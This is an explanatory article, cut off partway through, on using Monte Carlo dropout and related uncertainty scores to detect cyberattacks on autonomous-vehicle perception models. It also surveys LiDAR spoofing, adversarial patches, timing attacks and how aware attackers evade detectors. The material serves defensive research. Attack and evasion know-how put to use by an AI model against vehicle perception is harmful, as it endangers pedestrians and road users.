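# Monte Carlo uncertainty estimates as a second line of defence for perception models under cyberattack

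## What is being protected, and why is a second check needed?

Monte Carlo uncertainty estimation is a method for judging how far to trust a neural network's output. An engineer runs the network several times on the same input, with some random variation each time, and calculates an uncertainty score, a single number that rises as the answers differ more. Engineers use the method against cyberattacks in the hope that a tampered input will make the answers differ more.

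The networks being protected are perception models, which turn data from cameras, radar or LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of a vehicle's surroundings, such as objects, lanes or free space. The first detector is the primary mechanism for spotting an attack on such a model. A second line of defence is a check that can still raise an alarm if the first detector misses the attack, and the uncertainty score is one candidate.

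### One camera frame and one LiDAR sweep

Suppose a car with a camera and a LiDAR approaches a pedestrian crossing. The camera records an image. The LiDAR sends out laser pulses, times their echoes and produces a point cloud, a list of positions in three dimensions. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) gives typical rates of 30 to 60 camera frames and 10 to 20 LiDAR sweeps a second, so a frame often has no sweep from exactly the same instant. The car's computer therefore pairs each frame with the sweep whose timestamp is nearest, if the gap is within a set tolerance.

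A perception model then interprets the data. It turns the image into a set of detections, each with a box, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score, and the point cloud into three-dimensional boxes. Some designs combine the sensors' data before the model interprets them (early fusion), while others give each sensor its own model and merge the results afterwards (late fusion). Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that this choice matters for security. With early fusion, a disturbance in one stream can spread into the shared data before anything has checked it, whereas late fusion keeps separate results that a check can compare.

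The perception model outputs a list of objects with positions, velocities and labels. A planner computes a path from the list, and a controller turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey in security research), describe the assumption that each module can rely on the output of the one before it. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, the planner computes a path without accounting for them, and the car may not brake.

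Vehicles differ considerably in their sensors, and a defence that compares camera data with LiDAR data cannot work on a car without LiDAR. Gupta and Passerone count 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no LiDAR on recent Teslas, and 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars on Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxis.

### Where an attacker can act

The attacker can alter the scene itself. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defines the term for image classifiers. If a classifier C correctly labels a natural image x as l, so that C(x) = l, an adversarial example is an image x′ that is close to x but for which C(x′) ≠ l. Closeness is a distance between the two images, such as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. On the road the alteration is often plainly visible, because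 the attacker has to change an object rather than a file, for example with a printed patch, a pattern on the asphalt or light falling on a sign. In one experiment that Gupta and Passerone recount, reflected sunlight led a classifier to read a 30 km/h limit as 80 km/h.

An attacker near the car can target its sensors. Spoofing means feeding a sensor false signals, such as laser pulses that create LiDAR points where there is no object. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) says that LiDAR spoofing can create phantom objects, remove real ones or distort the shape of an obstacle. Removal is perhaps the most alarming. The University of Florida (2022) announced that its researchers, with colleagues in Michigan and Japan, had created a blind spot large enough to hide moving pedestrians in front of a vehicle. Cameras are also vulnerable, for example to sound waves that disturb image stabilisation and to electromagnetic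 interference in their circuits.

Attackers can also tamper with data on its way from the sensor to the model. Shahriar and colleagues changed only the timing of camera and LiDAR messages within the vehicle's network, leaving their contents genuine. Delaying the LiDAR data by a single sweep cut a standard measure of accuracy for detecting cars by up to 88.5%. In collaborative perception, vehicles share what they see, so a dishonest participant can supply fabricated data. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) examines this threat.

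Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) stress in *SoK*, another survey, that a perception error matters only if it survives fusion and the later modules, and that spoofing an object within five metres of a modern LiDAR remains difficult. Some errors do survive, as Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) showed in *AD²* by attacking two complete driving systems in CARLA, a driving simulator. They measured a driving score that combines route completion with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Blurring every camera frame cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13, and blurring roughly two frames a second cut it to 36. The other system, Interfuser, has a built-in safety controller. Its score fell only from 74 to 70 under the occasional blur, but the score also collapsed when the blur was continuous.

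### What it means to catch an attack

A detector's true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Both are needed to judge the detector, since one that flags every input has a true positive rate of 100%. In a car, even a low false positive rate causes frequent false alarms. At 30 frames a second, a detector that judges each frame separately and wrongly flags 1% of clean frames gives a false alarm about every three seconds.

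The true positive rate depends heavily on what the attacker knows. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists the attacker's knowledge, goals and capabilities among the headings of its official taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Attackers can be coarsely divided into unaware attackers, who do not take a given check into account, and aware attackers, who know of it and design the attack accordingly, with or without access to its exact parameters. An attacker may be aware of the first detector but unaware of the second, which is the most favourable case for a second line of defence.

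Carlini and Wagner measured how much an attacker gains by knowing about the detector. They rebuilt two detectors, both networks trained to recognise adversarial examples, and tested them on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The detectors caught about 98% of attacks by an unaware attacker but none by an aware attacker with full access, who had to distort the images only about 10% more than without a detector. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, the approach performed poorly even against the unaware attacker, flagging 40% of clean images in order to catch 70% of attacks.

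### Why first detectors miss

One kind of first detector looks for anomalies in the input. Engineers train it only on normal data, so it needs no examples of attacks, and it flags whatever looks different. *Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems* (2025) reports over 95% detection accuracy with fewer than 5% false positives in tests of seven attacks in CARLA. The mean anomaly score for camera images was 0.00 in normal driving and about 0.38 under attack.

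That gap is impressive, but the camera attack turned 80% of the pixels black or white, which any passenger would notice. The researchers did not fully explore subtler adversarial examples and acknowledge that these might get past the detector. Their second sensor was an event camera, which reports changes in brightness instead of whole frames. With a protective filter running, its mean anomaly score was 0.55 under attack, lower than the 0.61 of normal driving, so an alarm triggered by high scores would tend to miss the attack. Detection alone also did not keep the car on course. Attacks on the camera and depth sensor still caused 30–45% drift from the planned trajectory after filtering, although the defence against false GPS positions worked fully.

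Sahu and colleagues found the same unevenness when they tested existing anomaly detection methods on three attacks. One method identified every blurred image but put nearly all the remaining images in a single class, so it could not distinguish the other two attacks, ghost objects and electromagnetic interference, from clean driving.

Their own detector is of a different kind, a learned attack classifier, which trains on labelled examples of attacks. It compares three overlapping camera views and two successive moments. It made no errors on 4,450 test samples from a route it had not seen in training. But the test used the same three simulated attacks as the training data, and they assume an attacker who does not know about the detector, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle a fourth attack. *AdvSerial* (2026), which attacks pedestrian detectors mounted on roadside infrastructure,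 tested a learned detector of adversarial patches on 525 real-world images, and the detector flagged one.

Consistency checks depend less on known attacks because they look for contradictions between sensors, models or moments in time. For example, *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares an object detector with a model that outlines each object in the same image, on the reasoning that a perturbation will seldom mislead both in a matching way. Fusing several sensors offers related protection. Zhang and colleagues observe that a camera may still capture an object that an attacker has erased from the LiDAR data. They also found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested against fusion, so many published attacks may be weaker than they look.

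A false picture of the scene can still be consistent. Khan and colleagues simulated a coordinated attack on camera and LiDAR that produced high-confidence phantom objects on which both sensors agreed. Checking consistency over time may not reveal an attack either. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a static pattern caused position errors that shifted smoothly with the viewing angle, as they would with real movement. Shahriar and colleagues argue that three published consistency checks would miss their timing attack, because old but genuine data still show plausible objects on plausible paths. *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of camera systems that follow a moving target, describes how an attacker who knows about the defence can design the attack to stay consistent across models and frames.

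Redundancy sometimes gives less protection than it seems to. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested a commercial stereo camera, which estimates distance by comparing two images taken side by side, with a scratched glass cover over one lens. The distance estimate was still wrong, even though the other lens had a clean view.

### The stereo-camera study of September 2026

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue et al., 2026) also examines stereo cameras and describes a weakness in how they match their two images. On one commercial camera, the team made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were. In a real-world driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework, and in simulation the attack worked at speeds up to 40 km/h. Classical matching algorithms, deep-learning models and a model that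 fuses stereo images with LiDAR were all vulnerable. State-of-the-art defences were ineffective, so the team developed new ones for the matching step itself.

The same errors can occur without an attacker, because regularly spaced objects, such as the slats of a fence, can also make the depth estimate wrong. "It becomes a safety problem," Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). If a fence caused such an error, even a flawless attack detector would correctly raise no alarm, and the car would still have the wrong distance.

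### Robustness, detection and reliability

The fence is a good reason to separate aims that discussions of defence often confuse. Making a model robust means making it hard to fool. Adversarial training aims to do this by having the model learn from attacked examples. Detecting an attack means establishing that somebody has tampered with the input, whether or not the tampering worked. A detector should therefore flag an adversarial patch even if it fails to fool the model.

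Knowing when the output is unreliable is a separate problem. Fog, a fence or a laser may each produce a wrong answer, and the vehicle needs a warning whatever the cause. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, treat this as the proper aim of a safety monitor, a component that watches for unsafe outputs and triggers a corrective action. They argue that monitors should be judged by how many wrong predictions they catch rather than by how well they spot unusual inputs, because some unusual inputs are harmless and some ordinary ones lead to errors.

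A second line of defence built on an uncertainty score estimates how reliable a prediction is and treats low reliability as evidence of an attack. This inference can fail in two ways. Bad weather may raise the score when there is no attack, and an attack may leave the score low, because a network can be confidently wrong. Ferreira and colleagues expect the second failure to be common, since they think adversarial inputs are likely to fool generic monitors and require specific ones. If they are right, a score that works well on fog may do little to detect attacks, even when the attacker doesn't know the score is being used.

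## How do repeated random passes produce an uncertainty score?

A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input. A classifier outputs a list of class probabilities, and Gal and Ghahramani (2015) warn in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* against using the largest one to judge how far to trust the answer. Softmax, the function that turns a network's final values into probabilities, can produce a value close to 1 for an input unlike anything in the training data. In *Defensive Perception*, Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023) observed this problem in a classifier trained on upright handwritten digits. When they rotated the test images in steps of up to 90 degrees, its performance fell by over 90%, but its confidence fell by only 14%.

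Unlike a single pass, repeated random passes show how much the answer depends on the network's exact weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If small random changes to the network change the answer, the training data probably did not determine it.

### Averaging over plausible networks

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights, although many other settings would fit the training data about equally well. These alternatives tend to agree on familiar inputs and may disagree on strange ones. Bayesian statistics takes all of them into account by giving each setting θ a probability. The prior, p(θ), describes which weights are plausible before training. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data D:

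p(θ|D) ∝ p(D|θ) p(θ)

The result is the posterior, which is high for weights that were plausible to begin with and also fit the data. To predict the label y of a new input x, one averages the predictions of all possible networks and weights each by its posterior probability:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,θ) p(θ|D) dθ

This is the Bayesian model average. Nobody can calculate the integral exactly for a modern network, because it has as many dimensions as the network has weights, often millions. Monte Carlo sampling replaces it with an average over T random draws:

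p(y|x,D) ≈ (1/T) Σₜ p(y|x,θₜ), where each θₜ is a random draw from p(θ|D)

The random error from averaging T passes shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, however many weights the network has. It is harder to sample from the posterior, so practical methods draw from a substitute distribution, q(θ), that is easier to sample. If q(θ) is a poor approximation of the posterior, extra passes make the estimated spread more precise but don't correct it.

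### MC dropout, step by step

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from fitting their training examples too closely. During training, the software switches off randomly chosen units (the network's individual computing elements) by setting their outputs to zero, so the network cannot come to rely on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off once training ends and scale the weights to compensate. In MC dropout, they leave it on. The procedure that Gal and Ghahramani describe runs as follows:

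1. Place a dropout step before each layer of weights and train the network as usual. For every unit, the software draws a 1 with some fixed probability and otherwise a 0, and a 0 switches the unit off.
2. At test time, keep the dropout steps active. The trained weights themselves stay as they are.
3. Run the same input through the network T times, with a new random choice of units each time. Every pass therefore uses a different thinned version of the network.
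4. Store the output of each pass. For a classifier, this means the whole list of class probabilities, because the winning label alone does not show how close the decision was.
5. Average the T outputs to get the prediction, and calculate their spread to get the uncertainty score.

Gal and Ghahramani tried this on LeNet, a small image classifier they had trained on MNIST digits. They rotated an image of a 1 progressively to make 12 images and ran each through the network 100 times, with each unit having a 50% chance of being off. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the remaining five 7. For the images labelled 5, the outputs varied so much between passes that the ranges for competing digits overlapped. This spread showed that the label deserved little trust, even though a single pass could have given 5 a high probability.

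The theory behind the method assumes dropout before every layer of weights, but this experiment used it only before the last fully connected layer, as was usual for image networks. All 100 passes therefore shared the same features from the earlier layers, and only the final step varied. The placement of dropout determines which parts of the network the score can test. The number of passes also matters, though Gal and Ghahramani, who used 1,000 for some of their plots, found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate.

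### Adding dropout to a finished network

A carmaker may not want to retrain its existing perception model. In *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023) examine what happens when engineers add dropout only after training. They focus on regression, where the output is a number rather than a label. They expect a high dropout rate to damage predictions quickly, because a network that has never trained with missing units should tolerate their loss less well. A very low rate leaves the predictions intact, but then the passes hardly differ and the spread is far smaller than the network's actual errors. Only a narrow range of rates is therefore useful.

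Their remedy is to multiply the variance of the passes by a constant C, which they calculate on N validation examples with known answers:

C = (1/N) Σₙ (squared error on example n) / (variance of the passes on example n)

If C is above 1, the raw variance was too small on average. Rescaling makes more dropout rates usable. Ledda and colleagues tested the method on eight standard datasets and five crowd-counting benchmarks and found it competitive with dropout used throughout training. But multiplying every score by C leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so an alarm whose threshold is also multiplied by C goes off for exactly the same inputs. Any benefit to the alarm would have to come from a better choice of dropout rate.

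Vogt and colleagues added dropout after every two-dimensional convolution layer of DeepLabV3+, a network that assigns a class to each pixel of a driving scene. Dropout reduced its accuracy much less than Ledda and colleagues' argument would suggest. The error was 0.21 both without dropout and at a dropout rate of 40%, and it reached 0.34 only at a rate of 90%. This result comes from one network and one dataset, but it shows that the range of tolerable rates can be wide and that engineers need to measure it for each model.

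### What MC dropout actually samples from

Gal and Ghahramani justify MC dropout as a form of variational inference. In variational inference, one chooses a family of distributions that are easy to sample and then searches for the member q that lies closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Since the posterior itself is unknown, the search maximises an equivalent quantity:

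E_q[log p(D|θ)] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

The first term, an average over draws from q, is larger when the sampled networks fit the training data. The second penalises moving q away from the prior. In MC dropout, q consists of the trained weights with random columns set to zero. Gal and Ghahramani show that ordinary dropout training, with a standard penalty on large weights, approximately minimises the divergence between this q and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions.

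Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, consider the result essentially non-Bayesian. If dropout can remove each of P weights, there are 2^P on-off patterns, and MC dropout puts all its probability on that finite set of networks. In their example, which has 10 weights and a known true function, dropout produces 1,024 candidate functions, none of which is the true one. The candidates all come from zeroing parts of one trained set of weights, so the differences between them need not reflect what the data left uncertain. An engineer also usually chooses the dropout rate, which controls how widely the candidates spread. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, argue that any sensible approximation to a posterior must depend on the training data. If nobody tunes the rate on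 that data, they find it more natural to regard dropout as an ensemble of networks that share weights.

Requiring a collection of networks to include the exact true function is a harsh test, and any finite collection would probably fail it. For an alarm, it matters more whether the spread grows on unfamiliar inputs, and the experiments conflict on this. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and had them predict values well beyond the period in the data. The spread grew with distance from the data in networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and block negative ones, but stayed bounded in networks with tanh units, whose output levels off.

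Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found no such growth even with ReLU units. They fitted a known curve using 15, 50 or 150 noisy points, with a gap in the middle of the data. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian network sampled by a more exact method both gave higher uncertainty inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the spread of MC dropout stayed roughly constant everywhere. In a two-dimensional version, the dropout network's spread did not rise inside a hole in the data, even though its errors there were large.

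Both experiments used toy problems, with networks of four or five layers of 1,024 units in the carbon dioxide experiment and two layers of 32 in the one-dimensional gap experiment, so neither shows how a large perception model would behave. The negative result is still worrying for a second line of defence, because an unusual input can evidently produce a wrong answer without raising the score. Djupskås and colleagues got a better uncertainty profile by combining dropout networks trained from different random starts, because these networks disagreed most where data were scarce.

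### Deep ensembles, variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A deep ensemble combines several networks trained from different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use five networks by default and also shuffle the training examples differently for each. Every network learns from the full dataset. Giving each one its own random resample of the data made results worse, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. At test time, each network processes the input once, and the prediction is the average of their probabilities.

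A deep ensemble is not a Bayesian sampler in the strict sense. Training drives each network towards a peak of the posterior, whereas a proper sampler would visit weights in proportion to their posterior probability. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, write the ensemble as a distribution

q(θ) = (1/K) Σₖ δ(θ − θₖ)

in which δ stands for a point with no width. All K networks carry equal weight, and q gives no probability to the slightly different networks around each peak. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), a tutorial, names the same omission as the main drawback of ensembles. Their strength is that they can reach several distant peaks, while many other methods explore the surroundings of only one. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, have since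 placed both approaches within one mathematical theory, but this does not turn the members of an ordinary ensemble into posterior draws.

Adding some spread around each network in the ensemble seems a natural way to combine the two strengths. Jordahn and colleagues tested this with ensembles of up to 20 networks on image, text and molecular data. As the ensembles grew, the plain versions generally did better on ordinary test data, while the versions with added spread did slightly better on unfamiliar data. An alarm has to detect unfamiliar inputs, so the added spread may still be worthwhile even if performance on ordinary data is somewhat worse. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) reports that ensembles whose members also use dropout or similar randomness came closer to the true posterior than plain ones in several settings.

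The most common form of variational inference gives each weight its own bell curve. Training sets a centre and a width for each curve, which doubles the number of parameters. Each pass then draws a fresh value for every weight. This version, called mean-field, treats the curves as independent, so it cannot represent cases where a change in one weight compensates for a change in another. Le Folgoc and colleagues note that it tends to underestimate uncertainty as a result.

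Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws weights from the true posterior if it runs for long enough. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height is the negative logarithm of the posterior, so plausible weights lie in the valleys. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion in many small steps, and takes its final position as the candidate for the next draw. Because the simulation is slightly inaccurate, the algorithm then accepts or rejects the candidate based on the change in the particle's total energy. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) stresses that this step is essential because it separates valid sampling from a mere search for better weights.

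Running the sampler for long enough takes an enormous amount of computation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran the method on 512 specialised processors for a 20-layer network that classifies the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Each draw took 70,248 steps, and every step used the full training set. The whole run needed as much computation as over 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. Even then, nobody can prove that the sampler found every important region. Izmailov and colleagues saw little sign of trouble in the predictions, although some weights clearly differed between runs, and Jordahn and colleagues mention later doubts about whether the runs explored the full posterior. Samplers that use small batches of data need less computation, and they are improving. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can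 Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, report state-of-the-art results with one, but describe scaling to large models as a central challenge.

Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a reference for methods that need less computation. They measured how often those methods chose the same class as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, both on clean images and on images corrupted by, for example, added noise. The first row of the table compares one Hamiltonian run with two others, so its figures show roughly the highest agreement the other methods could be expected to reach.

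| Method | Agreement, clean images | Agreement, corrupted images | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 94.0% | 86.0% | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 79.3% | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 75.5% | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Single network | 85.5% | 72.0% | 83.4% | 71.0% |

The deep ensemble came closer to the reference than variational inference did, even though variational inference is more clearly Bayesian. The comparison did not include MC dropout. More surprisingly, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was no more accurate than a single network on corrupted images and clearly less accurate than the ensemble, so a more faithful posterior does not guarantee better predictions on corrupted inputs.

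It also brought little advantage in recognising unfamiliar images. Izmailov and colleagues measured the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a more suspicious score than a familiar one, using the model's confidence as the score. For photographs of house numbers, the chance was 88% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 85% with the deep ensemble and 99% with a specialised detector. Closeness to the true posterior is therefore at best a rough guide to how well a method will work as a second line of defence, and engineers have to test detection directly.

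### From stored outputs to one number

Whichever method supplies the passes, their T lists of probabilities are then reduced to one uncertainty score, which can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, such as a blurred shape that could be a person or a post, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is about which model is right, and could be reduced with more training data. Attack detection relies mainly on epistemic uncertainty, on the theory that altered inputs fall where the training data did not constrain the model.

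Smith and Gal (2018) set out the main measures in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. Let pₜ(c) be the probability that pass t gives to class c, and let p̄(c) be its average over all T passes. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread among the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely.

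Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities:

H(p̄) = −Σ_c p̄(c) log p̄(c)

Expected entropy is the average of the entropies of the single passes:

E[H] = (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

Mutual information is the difference between them:

MI = H(p̄) − E[H]

Sample variance measures directly how far the passes lie from their average, and here it is averaged over the C classes:

σ² = (1/C) Σ_c (1/T) Σₜ (pₜ(c) − p̄(c))²

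*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) uses the same relationship to divide total uncertainty, measured by predictive entropy, into a part due to the data (expected entropy) and a part due to the model (mutual information). On this reading, if all the passes give similarly uncertain predictions, the input is ambiguous. If each pass gives a confident prediction but the predictions contradict one another, the uncertainty comes from the model.

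Suppose a classifier has two classes, "pedestrian" and "background", and an engineer runs it four times on one image. The table gives the results for four possible sets of passes. Entropies are in nats (they use natural logarithms), so the maximum for two classes is 0.693.

| Probability of "pedestrian" in the four passes | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Sample variance |
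|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.240 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.562 | 0.527 | 0.035 | 0.013 |

When every pass gives a probability of 0.5, predictive entropy is at its maximum, but mutual information is zero because the passes do not differ. When the passes alternate between 0.99 and 0.01, the average is again 0.5 and predictive entropy is the same, but mutual information is high because almost all of that entropy comes from disagreement between passes. An alarm based on predictive entropy could not distinguish the two images, while one based on mutual information would go off only for the second. Smith and Gal therefore regard mutual information as better suited to detecting attacks, since a naturally ambiguous image,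 such as a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, should not set off the alarm.

Four passes of 0.99 give low values on every measure. That is the desired result if the image really shows a pedestrian, but the values would be the same if an attack had led all four passes to the same wrong answer, because the passes would still agree. The passes of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 vary more mildly. Their mutual information is only 0.035 because most of the entropy is present in the individual passes, so a threshold for mutual information may have to be far below one for predictive entropy.

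Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, since expected entropy is never negative. So if the average prediction is confident, both scores must be low. Sample variance usually behaves much like mutual information. Smith and Gal show that the sum of the class variances is the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information. In the contradictory example, this sum is 0.48 and the mutual information is 0.637. In the mild example, they are 0.025 and 0.035. The approximation is rough, but both measures rank the two examples in the same order.

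Smith and Gal point out that earlier work on detecting attacks used expected entropy, mutual information and variance, often with little attention to the choice. Two studies that both report on "dropout uncertainty" may therefore have tested different scores. The choice matters because expected entropy is 0.056 both for the contradictory passes, which most need to be flagged, and for four confident passes that agree.

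### A Dirichlet score from 2026

Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues (2026), in *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, keep the passes of MC dropout but calculate a different score. They assume that the probability lists from the passes follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of numbers that add up to 1. A single strength parameter, S, controls how tightly these lists cluster around their average. Earlier methods train a network to output such a distribution in a single pass. Hoblos and colleagues instead estimate S from the mean m and variance v of the predicted class's probability over the passes:

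S = m(1 − m)/v − 1

The uncertainty score is u = K/|S|, where K is the number of classes. If the passes agree closely, v is small, S is large and u is near zero. For the mild example above, with m = 0.75, the score is about 0.2.

On MNIST, with 100 passes per image, the median score was 0.33 for normal test images and 19.19 for images of clothing, which were not in the network's training data. Strong noise cut the network's accuracy from 99.25% to 9.74% but raised the median score only to 0.53. On a table of Titanic passengers, noise reduced accuracy from about 78% to 63% and raised the median score from 0.026 to 0.028. Hoblos and colleagues count this as detection of noisy data, but a difference that small would give an alarm little basis for telling noisy data from clean data. They did not test adversarial examples.

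When disagreement is extreme, S can also fall below zero. The method therefore uses its absolute value, but past that point greater disagreement lowers the score. With four passes and the usual sample variance (which divides by T − 1), probabilities of 0.99, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.01 give a score of about 9.1, while total contradiction (1, 0, 1 and 0) gives only 8. With 100 passes, the reversal affects only near-total contradiction, so it may rarely matter in practice. But the score has no fixed upper limit, so an engineer cannot read it as a percentage.

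### Outputs that are not a single label

A perception model usually outputs more than one label. In segmentation, where every pixel gets a class, an engineer can apply any of the formulas above to each pixel to get an uncertainty map. The next step is to condense this map into the single number the alarm needs.

Vogt and colleagues base their pixel score on votes. Each of n passes votes for its most probable class, and v_c is the number of votes for class c:

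score = 1 − exp(v_max/n) / Σ_c exp(v_c/n)

Here v_max is the vote count of the winning class, and the sum covers only classes with at least one vote. With five passes, a unanimous pixel scores 0, a 4–1 split scores 0.35 and a 3–2 split scores 0.45. When votes are split between two classes, a single differing vote therefore produces most of the possible increase in the score.

Votes are simple to store, but they don't record whether each decision was narrow or firm. Four passes that output 0.51, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.49 split the vote evenly and produce the highest two-class score, 0.5, although their mutual information is only about 0.0002. This may partly explain why Vogt and colleagues saw high scores along the edges of objects even in daylight, since pixels on a boundary can easily be classified either way.

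Averaging the scores of all pixels gives one score for the frame. This works well for a change that affects the whole image, such as nightfall, but poorly for a local attack. Suppose a pedestrian covers 1% of the image and three passes split 2–1 on each of those pixels. Each pixel then scores 0.42, but the frame's average rises by only 0.004. Vogt and colleagues measured averages of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 on ordinary driving videos with three passes, so normal variation could easily hide the change. An engineer could instead use the highest average within any small region, or score only the road ahead, but a few noisy pixels might then cause more false alarms.

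Object detection adds a matching problem, because each pass returns its own list of boxes and the lists may differ in length. The software must first identify which boxes refer to the same object. A common measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The software groups boxes whose overlap exceeds a chosen threshold. If the threshold is too high, slightly shifted boxes around one pedestrian count as several objects, and if it is too low, two people walking side by side merge into one.

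Engineers can then measure disagreement within each group in several ways. The class probabilities give a mutual information, the box corners give a variance in pixels or metres, and the share of passes in which the object appears indicates whether it exists. An object that appears in six of ten passes is suspect even if the six boxes match perfectly. Engineers must decide how to combine these measures, and whether the alarm should respond to the most uncertain object in the scene or to the average across objects.

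This approach can miss removal attacks. If a pedestrian disappears from every pass, there are no boxes to group, so the pedestrian gets no uncertainty score, and the remaining objects may all look certain. Keeping weak candidate boxes that the detector would normally discard can help, but only if at least some passes still produce one for the pedestrian.

A grid at least gives every place a score. The software divides the ground around the car into cells, and the model uses the LiDAR points to estimate the probability that each cell is occupied. This is again a two-class problem, so the four-pass example applies. A cell hidden behind a lorry might get a probability of 0.5 in every pass, which gives high predictive entropy and zero mutual information. A score based on predictive entropy would therefore rise in ordinary traffic wherever the view is blocked. The engineer can restrict the score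 to cells on the planned path, where a mistake matters most. But if an attack makes an occupied cell look empty in all passes, its score stays low, as with any other confident error.

For a steering angle or a distance, the output is a number, so entropy over classes gives way to variance. With MC dropout, Gal and Ghahramani calculate it as

variance = (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − ȳ² + 1/τ

where ŷₜ is the output of pass t, ȳ is the average and 1/τ is a constant that represents noise in the data. Because the constant is the same for every input, it cannot help distinguish an attacked image from a clean one. In the ensembles of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, each network predicts both a mean μₘ and its own variance σₘ². The total variance is then the average of the σₘ² plus the variance of the means, so the aleatoric part can change from one input to the next, and the disagreement between networks remains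 available as a separate score.

When the model outputs a number, such as a steering angle, the average of the passes can be dangerous. Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle that it could avoid on either side. Two passes give a steering angle of 10 degrees left and two give 10 degrees right. The average is zero, which would send the car straight at the obstacle, although no single pass gave that angle. The standard deviation of 10 degrees is then the only sign of trouble, and a system that keeps only the average discards it.

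## Why would an attack raise the score, and which attacks leave it low?

The hope that an attack will raise the uncertainty score rests on a short argument:

1. Attacked inputs lie away from the training data.
2. Plausible models disagree about inputs that lie away from the training data.
3. Disagreement between the passes is therefore a sign of an attack.

Each step is plausible and has some experimental support, but each has exceptions, and a single exception is enough for an attack to leave the score low.

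### Do attacks move inputs away from the data?

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, so one can treat it as a point in a 784-dimensional space. Almost every point in that space looks like static. The images that look like digits occupy a thin region, which researchers call the data manifold. An attack changes pixels to change the label, whether or not the result is a likely image, so one would expect the attacked image to lie off the manifold.

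Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, looked for this effect in networks trained on MNIST. Their attack shifted every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction made the current label less probable. As the shift grew, an ordinary network soon gave wrong labels with high confidence. Dropout networks also gave wrong labels, but their predictive entropy kept rising. Li and Gal took this as a sign that the images had left the training distribution, but they warn that an attack designed to make the smallest possible changes can keep images near the training data.

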